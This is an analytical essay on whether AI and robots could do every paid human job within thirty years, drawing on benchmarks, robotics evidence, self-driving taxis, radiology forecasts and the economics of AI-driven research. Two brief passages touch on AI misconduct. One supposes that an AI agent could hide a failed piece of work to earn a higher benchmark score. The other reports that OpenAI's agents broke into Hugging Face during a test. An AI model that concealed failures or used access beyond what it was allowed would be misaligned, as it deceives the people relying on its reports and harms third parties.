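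METR's tasks have become too easy for the strongest models. In May 2026 it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough of the long tasks. If a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. The 16-hour figure is therefore a lower limit, and we can't use it to judge how much better the newest models are.

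The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the RLI, using the times freelancers had reported for each project. It didn't work, because the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. If a model passes 16 percent of projects whether they are short or long, there is no length at which it passes half, so it has no 50 percent horizon.

METR's numbers are hard to apply to other kinds of work. If they carried over to freelance projects, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would pass more than half of all projects shorter than that. The median RLI project took 11.5 hours, so the shorter half alone would give the model an automation rate above 25 percent. Fable 5, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored 15.8 percent.

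In software, how long a task takes a person is probably a good guide to how hard it is for AI, because longer programs usually have more steps that depend on one another. It is a less reliable guide in freelance work. Some digital art may take a person 20 hours because of fiddly details that a computer can produce in minutes, while transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but still beyond AI. So time horizons are good evidence about software and related work, but a model with a one-month horizon could still fail at a task in another field that takes a person an afternoon.

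### What the tests leave out

The RLI covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring; jobs that require teamwork, such as project management; and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a score of 41 percent on these projects therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of all remote work.

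In all three tests in the table, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. A real client who orders a logo may see the first draft and realise that she wanted something less formal, and a good designer would have asked who the logo was for before drawing anything. Leaving out these exchanges makes the tests easier in one way, because the goal never changes, but harder in another, because the agent gets no feedback. Fable 5 failed a jewellery project partly because the prongs holding the stone looked crude. If a client had been able to point this out, Fable 5 might have produced an acceptable ring within an hour.

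These tests also don't measure what people learn over months in a job. A bookkeeper in her second year knows which supplier tends to send the same invoice twice, which manager forgets to approve expenses, and whom to ask when the totals don't match, none of which was written in a brief. The average RLI project, at 29 hours, is long for an AI test but shorter than a working week. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which suggests this omission could matter a great deal.

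The tests also put nobody's reputation at risk. A freelancer who passed off a generated picture as a rendering of her 3D model could lose the client and get a bad review, so she has a strong reason to admit that the model isn't working. An AI agent that hides the problem may get a higher score. Employers need workers who say when they are unsure, because otherwise someone has to check everything, but a pass rate doesn't measure whether an AI agent does this.

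Some results also take a long time to judge. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties and produced the first issues. This is far beyond anything the agents of October 2025 did on the RLI. But to find out whether the model can run a business, someone would have to leave it in charge for a year and see how much it earned.

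## Physical work and the state of robotics

A machine that could do all computer work still could not do most jobs. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used O*NET's data on working conditions to estimate how many American jobs people could do entirely from home. They found that 37 percent of jobs qualified, and that these paid 46 percent of all wages. The rest need someone to be there.

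Some jobs require a person to be present but involve little manual work. A receptionist has to sit at the front desk but lifts almost nothing, and a screen with a camera might do much of the job. So 63 percent is probably too high an estimate of manual work. It is a better estimate of how many jobs software can't take over unless someone reorganises the work or puts the software in a robot.

### Moravec's paradox

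In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to get a computer to play checkers like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this through evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has removed the ones that did it badly. The resulting brain circuits work so well that we don't notice how much they do. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and we are still bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match us.

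This explanation fits only part of what has happened, since it implies that machines should acquire the oldest skills last. Vision is extremely old, yet neural networks have been good at classifying photographs since 2012. Walking is old too, and several humanoid robots have completed a half-marathon in Beijing, according to 24 Канал's *Від наукової фантастики до реальності*, although the run pushed their hardware to its limit. Handling unfamiliar objects, however, is still very hard for robots.

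A better explanation may be that we have recordings of some skills but not others. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), points out that people had already invented ways to store and transmit text, speech and pictures for other people to use, so developers could train machines on these recordings. Nobody has had a comparable way to store what a hand feels. Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, thinks this gap is the main reason robots are still clumsy.

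### How robots learn

Most industrial robots don't learn. An arm in a car factory welds the same joint thousands of times by following a script, which works because engineers have arranged everything around the arm.

Robots that learn usually start from demonstrations. An operator controls the robot remotely, for example by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy, and repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. Developers then train a neural network to reproduce what the operator did when the cameras showed a similar scene. The robot can't do better than the operator, who usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

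The network is often a vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to movements of the robot's arm. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, so it can recognize a teapot before it learns to pour from one. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with networks trained for one task each, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

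In simulation, robots can practise without a human operator and without breaking anything. Thousands of virtual robots attempt a task, and the training program makes the actions that led to success more likely. Developers vary the weights, surfaces and lighting so that the skill doesn't depend on one setting. Simulation works better for teaching robots to move around than to handle objects. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without doing any harm, but reaching for a glass requires more precision, and the simulation also has to get the forces right when the fingers close.

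Data is a bottleneck because people have to produce nearly every demonstration. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a robot trained at one table may fail at another with different lighting and a different sock. He estimates that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data, so days of collection become weeks or months.

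Tesla and Figure, two American companies that make humanoid robots, hope to get around this by filming people. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. This is cheaper than remote control, but the video shows only where the fingers go, not how hard they press.

### Robots in homes and factories

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, probably has the best results in unfamiliar homes. It trained one model on data from about 104 homes and reports that a robot using the model could put away clothes and make beds in homes that were not in the data, though the robot often needed more than one try. A later model folded 50 new items of clothing in a new home, and the company gives success rates of 95 percent for T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent for jeans. The robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold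 an inside-out T-shirt.

DYNA Robotics has longer experience with an easier task, folding towels. In three months, its machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99 percent of them passed the quality check. A family's laundry is much more varied, however.

Humanoids in factories and warehouses also do narrow jobs. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina had worked for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about 72 an hour. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. This task is harder than lifting containers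 because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag.

All of these numbers come from companies that make or use the robots, and companies choose which results to publish. Independent tests are rare because they need expensive hardware and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks. The figure appears to come from a Stanford benchmark of chores in simulated homes, so it may reflect the limits of planning and control software more than those of physical robots. Even so, a 12 percent success rate is far below what the company videos might lead people to expect.

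RoboArena, another independent test, has volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs on real robots. It only ranks the programs, so the best one could succeed 20 or 90 percent of the time. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also describes signs of cheating, with some teams volunteering as judges but not completing all their assigned comparisons.

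Rivière and Denain ran no tests of their own, but they compared the public evidence for 14 tasks against fixed descriptions of what a robot would have to do. This is how they classified the tasks in February 2026:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
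| Validated in the lab | sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | taking a person through a building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | picking warehouse items; navigating under water |

Eleven of the tasks are mainly about handling objects, and only warehouse picking has reached commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan picks up books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. It is a fixed arm in an area without people, where Amazon controls the shelves, the lighting and the containers. Homes and building sites have none of these advantages. Rivière and Denain therefore think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining.

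### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work as well and more cheaply "within decades". He expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys a humanoid with even minimal dexterity. Digit's contract is consistent with that forecast, since a paid contract can lose money and moving containers takes little dexterity.

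Brooks notes that machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models depend on engineers first converting raw data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. He concludes that learning dexterity will also require the right data in the right form. That data has to include touch, which nobody yet knows how to record properly.

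To show how much touch matters, he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see and can feel the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip.

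Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Their training usually produces a rule for choosing what to do now from current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it.

The best reply is Holson's "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of 15 chores published in September 2025 that he thought would require progress beyond cameras and simple grippers. They included spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, without force sensors. A camera near the robot's fingers shows how their rubber bends and how the knife squashes the bread, and the network can estimate the forces from those images. Holson works at Brooks's own company, which makes robots on wheels, so he has little commercial reason to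 promote humanoids. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

Brooks's own example of language models also weakens his argument. He acknowledges that they succeeded without the experience of the world that researchers had thought necessary. Enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way, although the internet supplied the text for free and nobody has a similar supply of robot demonstrations.

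But the Olympic results are weaker than the list of chores suggests. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about 52 percent of attempts on average. The robot with the key took about five times as long as a person, and there was no evidence that it could open other locks. Cameras also don't help much in spaces they can't see into. One reader answered Brooks with the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she couldn't do what he and many factory workers do all the time, which is reach into a space they can't see, recognise objects by feel and pull out the right one. Holson says that nobody yet knows how robots will manage this.

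Brooks seems right that cameras alone won't give robots human dexterity, but this doesn't support a delay of several decades, because engineers can use other sensors. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has already attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, to record a person's movements and the hand's touch readings together. Brooks himself told a reader that he was arguing against training on ordinary video, not against other sensors. His argument is also about humanoids, while the capability claim allows a robot of any shape.

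### Durability and safety

Robots also need durable hardware, which better data can't provide. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Legs wear out too. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg told 24 Канал that a logistics company couldn't accept legs that failed after a few dozen kilometres.

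A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. Figure's humanoid costs about 130,000 dollars, according to Rivière and Denain. The hardware alone would cost 65 dollars an hour if the robot lasted 2,000 working hours, which is more than most manual workers earn, but only 6.50 dollars an hour if it lasted 20,000.

Walking robots are also dangerous to stand next to. Their powerful motors keep them balanced by putting a lot of energy into their legs very quickly, and if they fall anyway, the legs can hit whatever is nearby. The danger grows quickly with size, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so its legs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which rules out most care work.

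Holson prefers "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base and don't fall over when they lose power. They would suit hospitals and most kitchens, but they couldn't climb ladders.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the physical job in which machines have come furthest, but automating it took much longer than developers expected. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had cars on public roads in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience them within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the following year. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but Holson says he couldn't buy one until 2024, fifteen years after the first road tests.

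Growth since then has been fast. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and, according to Semafor's unnamed sources, plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September 2026 it operated in 15 cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*), or roughly 18 rides a day for each car.

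By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo made this comparison itself, and its estimate for human drivers could be off. But Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes, too many for luck to explain such a large difference.

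Remote operators still help when a car can't handle a situation, and depot staff charge and maintain the fleet. Brooks notes that "self-driving" used to mean a car that needed no further human control, and that every service so far has had people monitoring the cars remotely. These cars would not quite meet the survey's definition of "unaided". The capability claim depends on whether the whole service, including its operators, costs no more than one with drivers. Empty trips add to that cost, and nearly half of the miles that Waymo's cars drive in California are without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

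Sceptics in 2012 were right that driverless taxis would take far longer to finish than the first demonstrations suggested, but anyone who concluded that machines would never do the job was wrong. Taxis are an imperfect guide to other manual work, though, because a car has to avoid contact with objects, while a robot in a kitchen has to handle them all day.

### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts for particular robots are more cautious than many company promises. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), while the public expected 12 percent. The panel's question about AGI covers only non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), so the answers don't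 show when the panel expects AI to do manual jobs.

In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video would go on sale for under 20,000 dollars before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). A robot could meet that description and still learn most tasks badly.

Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?* describes a 2025 robotics conference in China where researchers and industry experts debated whether humanoids could replace human workers within 25 years. Most agreed that human-level fine manipulation would need significant research first, but they disagreed about what would follow. The Chinese industry leaders at the Boao Forum in March 2026 know the machines well, though some of them also sell the technology. Their estimates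 of the time until a breakthrough to mass adoption ranged from two years to a decade, according to CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?*

Even after a breakthrough, companies would have to build the robots, which takes factories and parts that can't be copied like software. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, treat manufacturing as a separate limit on how fast robots could spread. It would delay adoption for years without making the claim about AI's capability false.

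### A plumber in an old house

Suppose a damp patch appears on the kitchen ceiling of a house built in 1920. A plumber works out that the water probably comes from the bath, lifts a floorboard and reaches between the joists until she feels a wet joint. The nut has corroded, and she has to turn it hard enough to loosen it without cracking the old pipe. The new fitting is a slightly different size, so she finds an adapter in the van, then runs the bath to check that the leak has stopped.

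An AI could probably help with the diagnosis today, but the repair is much harder. Connecting cables inside a cramped PC is perhaps the nearest test, and no robot had attempted the whole task when Rivière and Denain reviewed it. Working in open space, one robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each. The best attempt at furniture assembly used only one type of plank, and a person put in all the screws.

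The plumbing robot would have to find its way around an unmapped house, including the stairs and the space under the floor. It would need hands that are strong, slim and waterproof, with a sense of touch good enough to find a joint it can't see. It would have to apply what it learned in other houses to pipes that several generations of plumbers have altered. It would also have to be much more reliable than a laundry robot, which can pick up a towel it drops, because cracking a pipe may flood the kitchen.

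Speed would matter more for plumbing than for laundry. If the robot took four times as long as the plumber, a two-hour repair would take eight hours, with the water off all day. If she charges 150 dollars an hour, the robot would be cheaper only if it cost less than 37.50 dollars an hour, including transport, supervision and any damage.

The machine doesn't have to imitate her. Contractors already repair some drains without opening the floor, by inserting a new lining from one end. Builders could also put the pipes in new houses where a simple robot could reach them, just as warehouse owners arrange shelves for their machines. But the owner of the 1920 house would have to tear out walls and floors to move the pipes, which would cost far more than fixing the leak. A fair test for repairs like hers would be to send the robot into a hundred old houses it has never entered and check a month later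 how many ceilings are still dry.

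## Whether thirty years is long enough

Machines can't yet do the plumber's job or most freelance projects, but the capability claim is about what they could do by about 2056. Thirty years is a long time in computing. In 1996, no computer had beaten a world chess champion in a match. One way to guess what the next thirty years will bring is to extend a trend. The best-measured trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

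### Extending the trend

The longest horizon METR had listed by May 2026 was 16 hours or more. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. A thirty-year career is 60,000 hours, or about twelve doublings away. Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, down from every seven.

| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | One every 4 months | One every 7 months | One every 2 years |
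|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | about 2 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| A career (60,000 hours) | 12 | 4 years | 7 years | 24 years |

All of these fit into thirty years. Thirty years would be too short only if each doubling took more than two and a half years, over seven times as long as recent ones. So the capability claim depends little on whether the doubling time is four months or seven, and much more on whether the doublings continue and whether they happen in every kind of work.

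Nobody can check the later doublings in advance. To measure a one-year horizon, METR would need tasks that take skilled people a year or more.

Most of METR's tasks are in software and related fields, but there is some evidence of steady progress in other text work. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes an MIT study of more than 3,000 text-based tasks from across the economy. Workers from the relevant jobs made over 17,000 evaluations of AI answers. They judged 47 to 73 percent of the answers, depending on the type of job, minimally sufficient to use without edits, which is a lower standard than matching a professional. If current trends continue, the researchers expect that share to reach 80 to 95 percent on most such tasks by 2029, but the study left out manual work.

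### AI that does AI research

The trend could also speed up, because AI companies now use AI to do AI research. Better models could make researchers more productive, helping them sooner build even better models, which could speed up research further.

By their own figures, the companies rely heavily on AI. Nolan (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced.

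These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not necessarily how much it speeds up their research. Anthropic itself says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. By this they mean that AI's contribution alone would keep speeding up progress, even if companies added no more researchers or chips. In their model this happens if

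return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while the inputs to research have also about tripled. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The effect of better algorithms is roughly 6.5, the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7. The remaining factor therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to add about 15 percent to research effort.

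To estimate how much each point actually adds to engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9 percent. At 15 percent a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, especially since they think the fourfold figure is too high.

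This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Putting that into the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists write that the evidence for bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

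An acceleration could also fade. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and so far agents have mostly made the easiest improvements, the low-hanging apples. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that self-improvement may stall if developers can't evaluate new systems as quickly as AI can produce them.

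Whether the capability claim holds also depends on which skills accelerate. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI may become superb at that kind of problem without getting much better at calming a frightened patient. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Power, chips, data and money

Progress could also slow, because it has depended on rapid growth in computing. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about 150,000-fold in ten years. Better chips could provide part of the increase, but the rest would take more money, factories and power stations than any economy could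 supply for long.

One limit is opposition from local residents, which stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Funding is another, because investors cover much of the laboratories' spending, and budgets could shrink quickly if investors lost confidence.

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing power, but researchers need computing power to find them. By one estimate, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, the result might mostly be more experiments waiting to run. Some improvements also work only at very large scale, so they would do little good until someone could afford a training run of that size.

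Data may also limit progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as filtering out bad text before training. A company probably gets the benefit of filtering only once, but it can keep making new practice problems for its models, and AI could help write them.

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause in AI development, as Nolan reports. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September the Associated Press reported a wider pause, which OpenAI said it would end only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Pauses of a few weeks hardly matter over thirty years, and even a two-year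 pause by every company would leave 28, though a ban lasting decades would make a large difference.

These limits make the pace of progress more important. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a whole career in 2030, perhaps before money or power ran short. If it doubled every two years, the growth would have to continue until 2050.

### The last tasks in a job

A machine can't do a whole job until it can do every task in it. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and each has a 95 percent chance of being automatable by 2056. If these chances are independent, the chance that the whole job will be automatable by then is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent.

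The tasks probably aren't independent, since one advance in vision or dexterity would help with many of them. If a single breakthrough decided all 20, the chance for the job would be 95 percent. For a case in between, suppose AI research has a 90 percent chance of going well, which gives each task a 99 percent chance, and a 10 percent chance of going badly, which gives each task a 59 percent chance. Each task still has a 95 percent chance overall, but the chance for the job is about 74 percent.

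The capability claim is much more demanding because it covers every occupation. If there were 800 occupations, and machines had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being able to do each one, the chance that they could do all of them would be only 45 percent. Anyone who thinks the claim is likely therefore has to expect progress to be strongly correlated across jobs.

The last tasks to be automated are also likely to be the hardest, because developers tend to start with the easy ones. The remaining tasks may be rare, physical, or so dependent on local knowledge that nobody has good examples to train on. But the financial reward for automating a task grows as fewer remain. A machine that takes over one of a nurse's tasks may save a hospital very little while it still needs her for others, but a machine that takes over her last task saves her whole wage.

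Requiring high reliability could add years too. Suppose a machine succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks, and its risk of making a mistake that ruins the task is the same in every hour of work. It would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. To do 60,000-hour tasks with 99 percent reliability, the length of task it can handle would have to double about 18 times, six more than for 50 percent reliability. That would take 6 years at one doubling every four months, but 36 years at one every two years, which is longer than the thirty years allowed.

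The true number may be higher. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 percent success was about one-eleventh as long as at 50 percent, whereas a constant risk of failure would make it about a third as long. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with others, have proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind. But 99 percent success over a whole career is a higher standard than we set for people.

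Workers learn some things only on the job. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in the real world before developers can fix them, which takes time and requires willing test subjects. In some jobs the feedback is very slow. A manager may not find out until December whether January's budget was sensible, so thirty years would allow only thirty rounds of feedback. A company could run a thousand copies of an AI system and pool their experience, but each budget would still take a year to test.

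### Radiology since 2016

Radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other scans, is a good test of forecasts like these. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Inside Story quotes him as saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

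The software soon did well in tests. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these look for one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

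Good test results had misled people before. In 1998 regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 clinics used it on about 74 percent of mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and much of the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. But one of Mousa's readers points out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. Their work is closer to what Hinton had in mind, so it is a better test of his forecast than the hospital job.

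The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made scans faster and cheaper. But the number of radiologists per person has hardly changed in fifteen years, according to a Yale study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

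Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but rising radiologist employment is weak evidence about what machines can do. American public insurers pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. These rules would have limited even a perfect machine. But the software also lacked capability, because it had trouble with scans from other hospitals and needed a separate model for every question. Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis.

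*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* covers almost the same period as the capability claim and forecasts 26 to 40 percent more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023. The forecast combines only the numbers of people entering and leaving the profession, so it doesn't imply that machines will be unable to do the job by then.

Radiology is a good reason to add years to any forecast that relies on test scores, but a weaker reason to add decades, because Hinton allowed at most ten years for his forecast to come true, while the capability claim allows thirty.

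### When a capable machine costs more than a person

The capability claim also requires the machine to cost no more than the worker. In another MIT study that Krass describes, researchers used US Labor Department data to work out where computer vision, software that interprets images, would be worth using. They found that automation would be financially attractive for work that accounts for less than 4 percent of all American pay. Full automation was often possible but too expensive, and it made more sense to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people.

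Whether automating a task saves money depends largely on how many customers share the development cost. Suppose a factory inspector earns 40,000 dollars a year and spends a tenth of her time checking labels. A camera system that checked them instead would save 4,000 dollars a year. If the system cost 100,000 dollars to develop, a single factory would need 25 years to recover the money, but a hundred factories sharing the cost would each recover their 1,000 dollars in three months. General models that can do a new task from written instructions may avoid much of this cost, so the 4 percent figure is probably a poor guide to what they can do.

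Recent evidence on the price of individual tasks is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2's accepted freelance projects would cost less than the freelancers' average price, even if each one reached its spending limit. Research looks harder for AI. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one-percent speed-up. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the models started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times.

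Using an AI can cost more than hiring a person once checking and corrections are included. Suppose an expert who charges 100 dollars an hour can write a report in two hours. An AI writes one for 5 dollars, she takes an hour to check it, and half the time she has to rewrite it from scratch. The average cost is 5 + 100 + 100 = 205 dollars, which is more than the 200 she would have charged to write it herself. If only one report in ten needed rewriting, the average would be 125 dollars.

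Thirty years is probably enough to solve the cost problem for software. If the price of running a program halves every year, a program that costs ten times a worker's wage today will match that wage in a little over three years. Robot costs may fall more slowly, because robots contain motors and gears that someone has to make and replace. If a robot's cost fell by only 5 percent a year, it would take about 45 years to fall tenfold.

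### "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI as Normal Technology", a well-known essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will change the world profoundly but slowly. Many of the essay's arguments are about adoption, though people sometimes cite it against forecasts like the capability claim.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, each with its own delays: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by the rest of society. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. Even if they are right, AI could still become capable of doing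 any paid human job within thirty years.

Some of their other claims are about capability. They say that AI researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself, and that many fundamental research problems remain. They wrote this soon after the release of GPT-5, before the laboratories published their figures for 2026, but it is still compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Even if they are right, that wouldn't count against the capability claim, which only requires machines to do as well as people.

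They also think benchmarks exaggerate how much real work AI can do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that the easiest tasks to measure tend to be the least like the complex, context-dependent work of a profession. This is a serious objection to extending METR's trend to every job, and the example of radiology supports it.

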